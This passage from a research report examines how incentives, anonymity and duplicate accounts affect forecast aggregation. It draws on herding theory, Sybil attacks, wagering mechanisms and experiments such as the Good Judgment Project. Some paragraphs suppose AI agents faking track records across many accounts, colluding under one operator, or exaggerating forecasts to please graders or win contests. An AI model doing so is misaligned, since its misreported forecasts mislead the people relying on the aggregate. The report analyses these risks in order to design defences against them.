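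Some contestants think this way. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. He modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of winning a prize.

### Following whoever spoke first

In these models everybody reports at once. Forecasters who can see earlier reports may herd. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers who worry about their reputations sometimes copy others and ignore what they privately know. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Smart managers get real information and dumb ones get noise, and neither knows which he is. Because smart managers tend to see the same thing, even when it is misleading, disagreement suggests that somebody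 is dumb, and the second manager copies the first to avoid it.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment with the same title, showed that herding doesn't require smart managers to make the same mistakes. Suppose the shared belief in yes is 60% and private signals are right 65% of the time. The first expert announces her signal honestly. If she says yes, the shared belief rises to about 74%. A second expert with a no signal is then back at 60%, so she also says yes. She would have said yes whatever her signal, so a third expert learns nothing from her answer and faces the same choice. However many experts follow, all the announcements together reveal only the first expert's signal.

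The second expert would still say yes if she cared only about being right. Economists call this statistical herding, and it happens because a yes-or-no answer hides how confident she is. If she reported 60%, the third expert could work out her signal. Asking for probabilities should therefore remove much of the statistical herding, but it leaves reputational herding, where the expert doesn't want anyone to know that her signal disagreed.

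Scharfstein and Stein's original assumption is still relevant to AI agents, because an aggregator that raised an agent's standing for agreeing with others would create the incentive they describe. It would also reward copies of one model, which would tend to agree anyway.

Theory predicts that forecasts will bunch together when a judge infers ability from the reports, the forecasters are unsure of their own ability, and they have a strong shared expectation or an earlier report to follow. It predicts that forecasts will spread out when the rewards go to the few at the top, or when forecasters know that they are good. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, combine concern for reputation and competition in one model. The two effects cancel out only at one exact balance; more concern for reputation makes forecasts conservative, and more competition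 makes them exaggerated. If concern for reputation is strong enough, forecasters no longer reveal their exact estimates. Studies of named economists and analysts have found exaggeration more often than herding.

### What hiding the name changes

The Philadelphia Fed's survey publishes each economist's forecasts under a code number, so the public can follow a forecaster's record without knowing whose it is. Marinovic and colleagues give the arguments for and against this anonymity. In a 1993 description of the survey, Dean Croushore wrote that anonymity lets economists report what they really believe, even if it is extreme. He also reported the objection that forecasters may try less hard because they get neither credit for good forecasts nor blame for bad ones.

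Marinovic and colleagues point out that their theory doesn't predict honesty in an anonymous survey. If no reward depends on the report, the forecaster has no incentive either to lie or to tell the truth. According to industry experts, forecasters often seem to send the survey the number they have already prepared for public release. Changing it would be a nuisance, and the survey's editor might notice the difference. An operator of AI agents could easily send one forecast everywhere too.

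Hiding names from the public while letting the aggregator link each contributor's forecasts would remove the public prize and keep the track record. But contributors may value their weight in the combined forecast, which would then be a prize too. Bayarri and DeGroot studied this problem in the late 1980s, as Marinovic and colleagues recount. Suppose the aggregator multiplies each expert's weight by the probability she gave to what happened, then rescales the weights. Suppose also that an expert with a small weight believes an event has a 70% chance, while everybody else says 50%. An honest report multiplies her weight by 1.4 if the event happens and by 0.6 if it doesn't, or 1.16 on average. Reporting 100% raises that average to 1.4, because it doubles her weight with probability 0.7 and reduces it to zero otherwise.

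Someone who planned to forecast for years would not risk all her weight in the combined forecast on one question, but an operator who could replace the account for free might take that risk.

### One operator with 1,024 accounts

Duplicate identities are several accounts that one party runs and presents as separate contributors. Using them, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack, can give that party a good track record without any forecasting skill.

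Suppose a platform asks ten yes-or-no questions, which have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of answers. An operator opens 1,024 accounts and has each one submit a different pattern with complete certainty. When the questions resolve, one account has all ten right and a perfect Brier score of 0. A forecaster who honestly says 90% about events with a 90% chance averages 0.09, so she would rank below that account. The operator knew nothing about the questions, so the perfect account's next answer is no more likely to be right than a coin toss.

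An operator with some knowledge needs far fewer accounts. If each of the ten events has a 90% chance of happening, eleven accounts can cover the case where all ten happen and the ten cases where exactly one doesn't. There is a 74% chance that one of these accounts is right about every event.

Doing this by hand would be tedious, since one would have to run 1,024 accounts and make each look like a real forecaster. An AI agent can do that work for every account, including writing a plausible argument for each answer. A search for copied forecasts would find nothing, because no two accounts give the same set of answers. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier*, study public contests open to both people and AI agents, and treat free new identities as a basic condition.

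The same arithmetic applies when nobody is cheating. If a developer tries a thousand versions of an agent and publishes the record of the best one, or a reader looks only at the top of a leaderboard of a thousand bots, some of the winner's record is luck.

Longer records are the simplest defence. Covering every pattern of yes-or-no answers takes about a million accounts for 20 questions and more than a billion for 30. But that many questions can take years to resolve, and three other measures work sooner.

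If the aggregator verifies who operates each account and finds that one party runs all 1,024, it can score them as a single forecaster. On each question, half the accounts predict yes and half predict no, so their average is always 50% and their joint Brier score is 0.25. Only the aggregator needs to know who the operator is. Joint scoring fails if the operator recruits other people to register the accounts.

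If each account lost a $10 deposit when it did badly, the perfect record would cost roughly $10,000 to obtain. A one-time requirement is weaker than a repeated one, because an operator can meet it once and use the account for years. *Beyond Identity Creation* (2026) describes a scheme that requires proof in each period that every identity has used computing power. If each processor can support one identity per period, an attacker with 10 processors can never have more than 10 active accounts. Against 100 honest participants, that limits the attacker to 9% of the total weight, though a rich operator can buy more processors.

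**Payment for marginal contribution.** Prizes for rank give contributors a reason to enter under several identities. Zanolini and Le replayed the record of a recent computing contest and found that the winner of one period could have used two identities to take first and second prize, earning $9,600 instead of $6,000. They recommend paying for each improvement on the best public result. The same idea works for a shared forecast that contributors revise in turn. Suppose one contributor moves it from 50% to 70% and the event happens. The Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.09, a gain of 0.16. If she moves it to 60% with one account and to 70% with another, the accounts gain 0.09 and 0.07, the same total. If the event doesn't happen, she loses 0.24 either way.

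Another natural version of this measure does not resist splitting. Suppose the aggregator takes a plain average and pays each account according to how much worse the average would be without it. Ten people say 50%, one account says 100%, and the event happens. The account's marginal contribution is 0.043. If its operator adds an identical second account, each contributes 0.033, or 0.066 together. The second account gives the operator more weight in the average, and so more to gain or lose on the outcome.

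Contributors must also be able to lose money. Zanolini and Le prove that when scores contain independent, normally distributed noise, any rule that pays for real improvements and never takes money back will, on average, also pay for changes that do nothing. In their test, a check that compared one run of each version accepted a program 8 times out of 20 when only a variable's name had changed. They propose charging a fee for each submission that is at least as large as the average payment due to luck. Forecasts have the same problem because someone who guesses at random will sometimes be right.

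### Rewards that favour honesty

The oldest remedy is to pay every forecaster according to a proper scoring rule. This removes the contest motive because nobody's payment depends on anyone else's score. But Witkowski and colleagues observe that such payments are rare outside laboratories. One large prize attracts more attention and is easier to administer than many small payments. Paying by score also encourages duplicate accounts if the scores are always positive. If the payment is 1 minus the Brier score, the usual reversed scale, a forecaster who always answers 50% earns 0.75 per question with one account and 75 with a hundred.

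Witkowski and colleagues looked for a contest with a single prize in which honesty is always the best strategy. They prove that no contest can achieve this if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters, each one starts with a 1/n chance of winning, which then changes by

(own score − average score of the others) / n

where a perfect score is 1. A forecaster raises her chance only by raising her expected score, so honesty is best. Among the eleven forecasters who believe 70%, moving to 71% no longer helps and instead lowers her chance of winning by about 0.001 percentage points.

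The drawback is that the best forecaster usually doesn't win the prize. With n forecasters, the best one's chance of winning can't exceed 2/n, or 18% in a group of eleven. A second version holds one lottery per question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, the best forecaster almost certainly wins. But this version guarantees honesty only if forecasters think the questions are unrelated, which is doubtful for, say, ten questions about one war.

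Neither lottery deters duplicate accounts. Every new account starts with its own 1/n chance of winning, so the formula implies that an operator with ten accounts against ten equally good rivals wins half the time.

Wagering mechanisms can prevent this. *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2008) describes one in which each participant submits a forecast and a stake. Her profit is her stake multiplied by the difference between her score and the stake-weighted average score. Suppose she stakes $10 and scores 0.91, while others stake $90 in total and score 0.75. The average is 0.766, so she makes $1.44. If she splits the money equally between ten accounts, each makes 14.4 cents, so her total is the same even though the rule doesn't use her name. Lambert and colleagues prove in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (2014) that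 this is essentially the only rule that treats everybody alike, resists splitting and meets two further conditions on how payments scale.

The operator with 1,024 accounts would lose money here. Suppose each account stakes $1 on every question, and rivals with the same total stake always forecast 50%. The operator loses $128 per question, or $1,280 over ten questions. One account still ends up with a perfect record, so the scheme would be worthwhile if someone outside the market would pay more than $1,280 for that record.

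Wagering's honesty guarantee assumes that participants wouldn't change their minds after seeing other people's forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since forecasters normally think that others know something they don't. Chen, Devanur and colleagues (2014) also found, in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*, that participants can lock in a profit when others disagree. If two people stake $1 each on 20% and 80%, a third who stakes $1 on 50% makes 6 cents whatever happens.

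This also gives contributors a reason to collude. The two who disagree could agree to say 50%. All three scores would then be equal, so the pair would break even instead of losing 6 cents between them, and the third person would make nothing. The aggregator would receive two matching forecasts, with no sign that one of the pair had evidence for 80%. Rules that resist splitting don't prevent this, because the colluders really are different people. AI agents could collude without exchanging messages if one operator gave them all the same instructions.

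### Whose motive is it?

These theories describe people who want money or standing. When the contributor is an AI agent, up to three parties could supply the motive:

- the operator, who collects the prize and decides how many accounts to open
- the developer, who gains publicity if the model ranks highly
- the model itself, if it learned during training to produce answers that graders like

Many of the results require only that someone receives a reward and controls what the account reports. In the eleven-person contest, the agent could honestly report 70% and the operator's software could submit 71%. The scheme with 1,024 accounts also requires no strategic reasoning from the model. Zanolini and Le define the payoff as the total that an operator collects across all its identities, whether people or AI agents do the work. The remedies also apply to AI agents, since a proper scoring rule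 that pays the operator gives the operator a reason to set up the agent to report honestly.

Forecasts can become exaggerated without anyone intending it. Extreme forecasts raise a weak contestant's chance of finishing first, so overconfident agents will be overrepresented among the winners of short contests. If operators copy the winners' instructions, overconfidence spreads.

Reputational cheap talk requires someone who knows the honest forecast, anticipates how the judge will interpret it, and cares about the judge's later opinion. An operator building up an account could meet all three conditions. A single run of an agent has no memory of earlier forecasts and no stake in later ones, so it has no reputation to protect. It could still shade its forecasts toward what people generally expect if its training had rewarded answers that sounded reasonable to a grader, since such forecasts usually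 sound reasonable.

The developer's choice of training reward matters for the same reason. Training a model on Brier scores rewards honest probabilities, but a model trained to finish ahead of other forecasters can learn to exaggerate as contestants do, and might keep exaggerating on a platform that offers no prize and publishes no names.

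## Experiments with human forecasters

Experiments can separate three things that usually occur together: seeing other people's estimates, seeing who made them, and giving more weight to people with good records. Most vary only one, usually whether people see each other's estimates.

### Seeing what others think

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked each group six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, stayed anonymous, and answered every question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, everybody's previous answers for another two, and nothing about the others' answers for the remaining two. They earned money for estimates close to the truth, but not for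 agreeing with the others or beating them, so they had no financial reason to misreport.

When students saw other answers, their own moved much closer together, but the group's error hardly changed. The students also became more confident, and the correct answer tended to fall nearer the edge of their range of answers.

The finding is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the combined estimate did not get worse. The harm was mainly that the spread of the answers became less useful to the aggregator as a warning of error, since twelve answers clustered around a wrong number look more trustworthy than twelve scattered ones.

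The average the students saw was also a poor guide. Switzerland had 184 people per square kilometre, but the mean first guess was 2,644 because a few students guessed far too high. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and converts back, was 132. Lorenz and colleagues judged the groups by the geometric mean but showed them the ordinary mean, which is easier to understand.

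One side result suggests that even an anonymous audience can affect reports. Students' first estimates, made before they had seen anyone else's, varied less when others were going to see them, mainly on the crime questions. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that the students may have felt uneasy about being far from everyone else.

In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Zhi Da and Xing Huang (2020) found a clearer drawback to showing forecasters each other's estimates. They studied Estimize, a website where users forecast company earnings. Users who looked at more of the existing forecasts relied less on their own information. Their individual forecasts became more accurate, but the average forecast became less accurate. Because users choose how much to look at, Da and Huang also ran experiments with the site in which they hid other people's estimates for randomly selected stocks and users. The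 average of these independent forecasts was more accurate, and Estimize began hiding estimates from users in November 2015.

Individual forecasts can become more accurate while their average becomes less accurate. Suppose three analysts each have a private estimate of a company's earnings, with independent errors of variance 1. If they forecast without seeing each other's work, their average has an error variance of 0.33. If they forecast in turn, and each reports the average of all the private estimates so far, their error variances are 1, 0.5 and 0.33. The later forecasts are more accurate, but the first analyst's estimate now makes up 61% of the group's average, and the average's error variance rises to 0.46. Someone combining the forecasts could avoid this by using only the last one, but they would have to know the order and trust that every analyst had reasoned in this way.

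### Who gains influence

Other experiments have found that groups become more accurate when people see each other's estimates. The results are compatible, because estimates can converge either near the true answer or far from it. Suppose the true answer is 100 and three people guess 90, 110 and 160, for an average of 120. The spread would narrow equally if they revised their guesses to 95, 100 and 105 or to 145, 150 and 155, but the average would move to 100 in the first case and 150 in the second.

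| What the three people do | Guesses afterwards | Gap between highest and lowest | Mean | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their own guesses | 90, 110, 160 | 70 | 120 | 20 |
| All move halfway to the mean | 105, 115, 140 | 35 | 120 | 20 |
| Only the worst guesser moves, to the mean | 90, 110, 120 | 30 | 107 | 7 |
| The two better guessers move halfway to the worst | 125, 135, 160 | 35 | 140 | 40 |

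The gap shrinks by at least half whenever anyone changes their guess, but the error can fall, stay the same or double, depending on whose guess the others move toward.

In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) varied whose answers people saw. They recruited 1,360 people online, arranged them in groups of 40, and had them make an estimate and revise it twice. In decentralised networks, everyone had the same number of neighbours and saw their average answer. In centralised networks, one person in the middle influenced everyone else. A control group saw no other answers.

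The decentralised groups became more accurate because people whose first guesses were good tended to revise them less, so the average moved towards their guesses. The centralised groups improved if the central person's guess was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, and could get worse if it was not. Participants were not named, so the decentralised groups in effect gave accurate people more weight without anyone knowing who they were. A group of AI agents would get the same benefit only if its more accurate members were also harder to sway.

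Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues (2020) came closer to testing identified contribution in *Adaptive Social Networks Promote the Wisdom of Crowds*. Groups of twelve estimated the correlations in a series of scatter plots. Some members saw clearer plots than others, and the experimenters changed who saw the clearer ones partway through. Some participants worked alone, some had fixed neighbours in a network, and some could choose whom to follow. Another experiment varied whether participants saw nobody's past performance, only their own, or everybody's.

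Groups made better collective estimates when members could choose whom to follow and see how well others had done, and these estimates were sometimes better than the best member's. Members shifted their attention to whoever was performing well, and accurate members again resisted influence more. This is good evidence that visible track records can help a group. But the participants repeated one kind of task and got feedback after each round, whereas someone forecasting wars or elections may wait months to find out who was right.

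*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) presents a mathematical model that reproduces an earlier experiment. The model implies that whether social influence helps or harms a crowd depends on how diverse and accurate the crowd is to begin with. Among the Zurich students, for example, most guessed too low on all six questions, while a few enormous guesses made the mean too high. Seeing that mean pulled the low guesses up towards the truth, which probably explains why the groups' error fell slightly in that condition. The same feedback would have harmed a crowd that had started out too high.

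### Anonymous discussion: the Delphi method

The Delphi method is meant to let experts learn from each other without deferring to anyone. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s. A coordinator sends a questionnaire to each expert separately, summarises the answers, sends the summary back without names and asks for revised answers. This continues for a few rounds, and the final answer is usually the average or median.

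The anonymity is meant to stop the most senior or talkative person from dominating and to let people change their minds without losing face. The coordinator still knows who said what, so in this report's terms the experts are hidden from each other but not from the aggregator.

In an early trial, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to reduce American munitions production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and the final answers, after corrections, ranged from 167 to 360. Nobody could check which answers were right, so the trial showed only that the method produces agreement.

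Later studies used questions with known answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed them in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of independent first answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one, and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured group methods.

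These comparisons don't isolate the effect of anonymity, because members of a Delphi group also write instead of talking, answer several times and see a summary. Any of these differences might explain Delphi's advantage over meetings. The usual explanation for the improvement between rounds is that the better-informed experts keep their answers while the others move towards them, as in Becker's decentralised networks.

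The feedback that the coordinator sends to forecasters also affects how they revise their forecasts. In experiments by Rowe and Wright, people who saw others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only a statistical summary, but their changes were more likely to be improvements.

### The Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project was a research group led from the University of Pennsylvania. It competed in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Over four seasons, thousands of volunteers forecast the answers to 482 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon by a certain date. Half of the questions stayed open for at least 82 days, and forecasters could update their answers at any time. The project beat four other university-based groups.

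The researchers randomly assigned most volunteers to work alone, in teams of about 15, or in a prediction market. They also randomly chose some forecasters to receive about an hour of training in probability and common biases. Forecasters earned gift certificates for taking part, regardless of accuracy. The most accurate appeared on leaderboards, and the researchers invited the top 2% in each condition to become "superforecasters" the next season and work with other top forecasters.

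*Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), by Welton Chang and colleagues, reports that training improved individual Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each season. Teams were about 10% more accurate than people working alone over the first two seasons, according to *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds* (Medical Xpress, 2015).

An American Psychological Association release carried by Medical Xpress quotes Barbara Mellers, one of the project's leaders, as saying that team members could discuss their reasons but still submit anonymous forecasts, which protected dissent. Teammates could still identify each other by username, however. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) reports that most members did not reveal their real names, but all could see each other's accuracy scores on every question. They therefore knew who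 had been right before, though not that person's job or rank. Each member entered a separate forecast, so nobody had to agree with the team.

Horowitz and colleagues argue that this arrangement based status on accuracy and encouraged people to listen to whoever had a good record. This is a plausible explanation for the teams' success, but the experiment didn't test it because it had no otherwise identical teams with hidden scores. Working in a team also gave people more information and arguments.

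**The effect of joining a top team.** Horowitz and colleagues tested whether superforecasters were much more accurate than everyone else only because the project had selected the best people. They compared forecasters who narrowly qualified for an invitation to a top team with those who narrowly missed it. The two groups had almost the same first-season accuracy, and luck largely decided who was invited. The invitation improved second-season accuracy by about 0.27 standard deviations.

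Grouping good forecasters together therefore seems to make them better. But the invited forecasters also received training, as some ordinary teams did, and a flattering title that may have made them try harder. The comparison doesn't show how much the teammates, the training and the title each contributed.

**Combining the forecasts.** The project's aggregator used almost everything it knew about its forecasters. For ordinary teams in the final season, the method described in *Crowd Prediction Systems* worked like this:

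1. Keep only the most recent 20% of forecasts on the question.
2. Give more weight to people with better records, more frequent updates, more time spent on the site, and higher scores on tests of intelligence and political knowledge. The most accurate forecaster got about 16 times the weight of one with median accuracy.
3. Average the forecasts and extremise the result by raising its odds to the power of 1.5. An average of 70% became 78%.

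Superforecasters needed less adjustment. The aggregator kept 73% of their forecasts, gave the most accurate person about 13 times the median weight, and raised the odds to a power of 1.32, which turns 70% into 75%. The researchers set all these numbers using data from earlier seasons.

### Markets, polls and elite crowds

The project also compared polls with markets. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, more than 2,400 people were randomly assigned to one or the other and forecast 261 events. The market price was more accurate than a plain average of the poll forecasts. The team forecasts were more accurate than the market price once the researchers had weighted and extremised them.

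That market was a traditional one, in which people traded only with each other. The alternative is an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell and moves the price after each trade. *Crowd Prediction Systems* reports a randomised comparison on 147 questions, in which a market with an automated market maker had a Brier score of 0.211 and a traditional one had a score of 0.245. (The project's scores use the doubled scale, on which always answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.) The traditional market did worst on questions with few traders, where there may be nobody to trade with.

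The project's final season compared the better kind of market with team polls, using both superforecasters and ordinary forecasters. These are the Brier scores on 136 questions:

| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market with automated market maker | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team poll, plain average | 0.228 (430 people) | 0.166 (139 people) |
| Team poll, weighted and extremised | 0.203 (same people) | 0.156 (same people) |

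Choosing superforecasters reduced the error by about 21% in the main comparison, which used the markets and the adjusted polls. The difference between markets and polls was small enough to be due to chance. Adjusting the poll forecasts reduced the error by 11% for ordinary forecasters and 6% for superforecasters. A plain average of just two superforecaster teams, with 24 to 28 people in total, scored 0.176, which was better than all the ordinary teams combined, with or without adjustment.

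These figures suggest that track records are more useful for choosing forecasters than for weighting them. But the superforecasters had also worked together and received special treatment, so the table doesn't show what would happen if an aggregator just picked the best people from an ordinary crowd. The comparison between the superforecasters' market and their polls is weaker still, because the researchers did not assign superforecasters to the two methods at random. Those who had been superforecasters the previous season chose for themselves, and 85 of 107 chose polls.

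Past accuracy only moderately predicted future accuracy. The correlation between ordinary forecasters' rankings in one season and the next was 0.38 for polls and 0.20 for markets. A single large bet can decide a trader's earnings, so luck probably matters more in a market than in a poll. Yet people who reached the top 2% in a market and then moved to superforecaster polls did about as well there as people who had qualified through ordinary polls.

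### What the aggregators remove

The superforecasters' advantage does not show why adjusting an ordinary crowd's forecasts helps. In Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, the explanation comes from the Bias-Information-Noise model, which divides a forecaster's performance into three parts:

- *Bias* is a consistent error in one direction, such as always overestimating the chance of change.
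- *Noise* is variation that has nothing to do with the outcome. A forecaster who reacts to irrelevant news is noisy.
- *Information* is variation that does follow the outcome, because the forecaster has noticed something relevant.

The model estimates bias, noise and information from past forecasts and outcomes. Satopää and colleagues applied it to the Good Judgment Project's yes-or-no questions and found that averaging works almost entirely by removing noise. For untrained people working alone, 30 days before a question resolved, the reduction in noise improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07 on the ordinary scale. Averaging also increased bias and lost some information, which worsened the score by about 0.02. Prediction markets improved all three parts and were best at combining scattered information, although statistical methods reduced bias and noise slightly more.

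The researchers then tested three adjustments based on past outcomes: using only recent forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records who updated often, and recalibrating the combined forecast by shifting or stretching it to fit how earlier questions had turned out. Recalibration alone did about as well as any combination of the three, apart from a slight loss of information.

Recalibration can be used with anonymous pooling because an aggregator needs only its past combined forecasts and their outcomes, not anyone's individual record. The project might therefore have gotten much of the benefit of its elaborate formula without knowing who made each forecast. But recalibration sometimes added noise at long horizons, especially for untrained teams, probably because it had fitted chance patterns in the old questions.

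No other method clearly beat a simple average of superforecasters' forecasts, except when a question was close to resolving. The superforecasters probably shared most of the available information, so the differences between their forecasts were mostly noise. Similarly, when nearly everyone in the crowd belonged to one team, an aggregator designed to combine scattered information did worse than simpler averaging because it treated some of the noise in their forecasts as private knowledge.

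### Forecasters without records or names

Two lines of research test how much an aggregator can learn about forecasters without knowing their past accuracy. The peer-prediction method mentioned earlier selects forecasters without using outcomes, but it requires a record of which forecasts came from the same person. Wang and colleagues tried five versions. Some reward a forecaster whose answers rise and fall with another person's across many questions. Others score forecasters against the crowd's forecasts, which stand in for the outcome.

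The method's average Brier score across the 14 data sets was between 0.221 and 0.230, depending on the version, compared with 0.290 for a plain average of everyone's forecasts. These scores are also doubled. On one Good Judgment data set, the method did as well as choosing people by their true accuracy, which the aggregator could not have known at the time.

But a plain average is easy to beat. The table gives results for the project's four data sets and for three quizzes on which the crowd was often wrong. It includes an anonymous method that averages the log-odds of the forecasts and doubles the result.

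| Data set | Majority right | Plain average | Extremised average | Peer-selected average (five versions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment 1 | 90% | 0.206 | 0.116 | 0.122–0.137 |
| Good Judgment 2 | 92% | 0.174 | 0.080 | 0.065–0.079 |
| Good Judgment 3 | 95% | 0.114 | 0.066 | 0.070–0.073 |
| Good Judgment 4 | 96% | 0.151 | 0.065 | 0.059–0.071 |
| Quiz M1a | 58% | 0.452 | 0.681 | 0.326–0.459 |
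| Quiz M1b | 76% | 0.347 | 0.433 | 0.108–0.126 |
| Quiz M4a | 62% | 0.473 | 0.663 | 0.522–0.536 |

On the Good Judgment data, extremising without any identities was about as good as peer selection. The crowd was usually on the right side of 50%, so making its average more extreme helped. On the quizzes, extremising made the crowd's mistakes worse. Peer selection greatly improved the answers to M1b, where three quarters of the majority votes were right, but on M4a it did worse than both a plain average and always saying 50%. Linking forecasts to people therefore seems most useful when the crowd is unreliable but still contains a group of informed people who agree with each other. Giving similar answers can make a minority stand out whether it is informed or misinformed.

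An aggregator can also judge a forecast by the argument for it, without considering who made it. Kotamraju and Blanco (2021), in *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts*, collected 441 yes-or-no questions and 96,664 forecasts, each with a written explanation, from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. They trained a neural network to read the question, the forecasts and the explanations, then answer yes or no for each day the question was open. The network received no information about the forecasters.

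The network was right on 81.3% of days, compared with 78.0% for a vote that weighted each forecast by its stated probability. A version of the network given only the probabilities was right on 78.8%, so most of the improvement came from the text. These results used each person's latest forecast within ten days, which requires knowing which forecasts came from the same person. With only the current day's forecasts, the network was right on 80.0% of days and the vote on 73.8%.

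The text was most useful early on. In the last quarter of the time a question was open, the network fell behind the vote, with 84.7% accuracy against 88.2%, presumably because the crowd had good evidence by then. On the hardest quarter of questions, the network was right on 64% of days and the vote on only 29%. That gap exaggerates the network's advantage, because Kotamraju and Blanco defined hard questions as those that simple voting got wrong, and almost any other method would look better on them. The network did worse than the vote on the other three quarters of questions.

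The researchers also read 400 explanations from days when the network was wrong. Explanations for incorrect forecasts were about twice as likely to mention earlier forecasts (31.5% against 16%) and more likely to contain no logical argument (62.5% against 47.5%). People who cite the crowd may add little of their own. The study didn't compare reading the reasons with weighting by track record, so it doesn't show whether one could replace the other. A forecaster who knew about the network could also learn to write explanations that it rated highly.

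### A laboratory test of lying for reputation

Few of these experiments gave anyone a reason to misreport. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) created such an incentive in *Looking into Crystal Balls* to test the theory of reputational cheap talk. They divided 94 participants into reporters and evaluators.

The experiment used balls with a coloured shell and a hidden coloured core. The core, blue or orange, stood for the event to forecast. Each ball came from one of two equally likely urns. In the informative urn, the shell always matched the core, while in the other the two colours were unrelated. The reporter saw only the shell and didn't know which urn the ball had come from. If the shell was blue, she had to report blue, but if it was orange, she could report either colour. The evaluator then saw her report and the core, and estimated the chance that the ball had come from the informative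 urn. The higher the estimate, the more the reporter earned.

In some rounds, eight out of ten cores were blue. If a reporter saw an orange shell, the core was still 57% likely to be blue, so in theory she should lie and announce blue. In other rounds, only six out of ten cores were blue. An orange shell then reduced the chance of a blue core to 33%, and telling the truth could be her best strategy.

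With eight blue cores, experienced reporters planned to tell the truth 37% of the time, even though lying raised their expected rating by about 10 percentage points. With six, they planned to tell the truth 49% of the time, although lying lowered their expected rating by about 2 points. This difference supports the theory's prediction that people are more honest about uncertain events, but only 15% of reporters switched as the theory predicts. About 30% mostly told the truth in both situations, which Meloso and colleagues attribute to a dislike of lying. Another 41% mostly lied in both, including when it slightly reduced their earnings.

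The evaluators made mistakes too. When lying is common, a correct report of blue is weak evidence about the reporter, because she would often have said blue anyway. Evaluators should therefore have given less weight to whether such reports were right when eight cores were blue than when six were, but they gave it more. A correct report of blue received a rating 26 points higher than an incorrect one when eight cores were blue, compared with 19 points when six were. This extra weight reduced the reward for lying but didn't eliminate it.

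In another version, a computer rated the reporters and assumed they were always honest. With six blue cores, honesty was clearly the best strategy, and reporters learned to tell the truth. In Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Nunnari advises judging experts by how accurate their statements turn out to be rather than by the statements themselves.

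## Named and anonymous professional forecasters compared

Economists and stock analysts forecast for a living, so a public name can affect their pay, their clients and their next job. Some of their forecasts appear under a name and others don't, which makes them the closest natural comparison between the two. These are some of the main sources:

| Source | Forecasts | What users learn about the forecaster |
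|---|---|---|
| Survey of Professional Forecasters (Philadelphia Fed) | US economy, from about 40 forecasters each quarter | A code number |
| *The Wall Street Journal*'s panel | US economy, interest rates and the yen, twice a year | Name and employer |
| Toyo Keizai's survey | Japanese growth, from about 70 institutions each year | The institution's name |
| I/B/E/S, a commercial database | Company earnings, from stock analysts | The analyst's identity, unless withheld |

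Simply comparing the accuracy of a named survey with that of an anonymous one would be misleading, because economists choose which surveys to join, and those who enjoy publicity probably prefer the ones that print names. Researchers have therefore mostly looked for signs of distortion within a single source.

### Publicity and bold forecasts

Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) proposed that employers reward forecasters for publicity as well as accuracy. The most accurate forecaster of the year gets free advertising in the press, so forecasters whose employers value publicity should make bolder forecasts, as in a winner-take-all contest. The researchers found evidence of this in Blue Chip survey forecasts of US growth, although their data showed only which industry each forecaster worked in.

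Ashiya (2009), in *Strategic Bias and Professional Affiliations of Macroeconomic Forecasters*, objected that earlier researchers had tested only half of the theory. If forecasters sacrifice accuracy for attention, the industries whose forecasts are furthest from the average should also make the largest errors. Ashiya tested both halves on 26 years of growth forecasts from 53 Japanese institutions. Research institutes gain the most from press coverage, while trading companies use their forecasts only for internal planning. As the theory predicts, research institutes' forecasts were the furthest from the average. Trading companies' year-ahead forecasts were the closest to the average and more accurate than other industries'. Research institutes made the largest errors, but that difference could be due to chance.

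Ashiya checked whether forecasters might instead be bold because they had good reason to trust their own judgement, by comparing forecasters within each industry, where the value of publicity should be similar. Bolder forecasts were not more accurate in any of the five industries.

These results fit the publicity theory, but differences in skill could also produce them, since a poor forecaster will tend to be both far from the average and wrong. Every institution's name was public, so the data can't show what the same institutions would have forecast anonymously.

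Lamont (2002) studied economists in *Business Week*'s annual survey. Those who owned their own firms, and so had the most to gain from publicity, made more extreme forecasts. Forecasters also moved further from the average as they got older, which would make sense if a conspicuous mistake harms a young economist more than one with an established record. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, examined *The Wall Street Journal*'s panel from 1982 to 2002. They also found that independent forecasters were bolder than those at financial institutions, but forecasters did not become bolder with age. They cite a study of US unemployment forecasts in which boldness likewise varied with the employer's industry but not with age.

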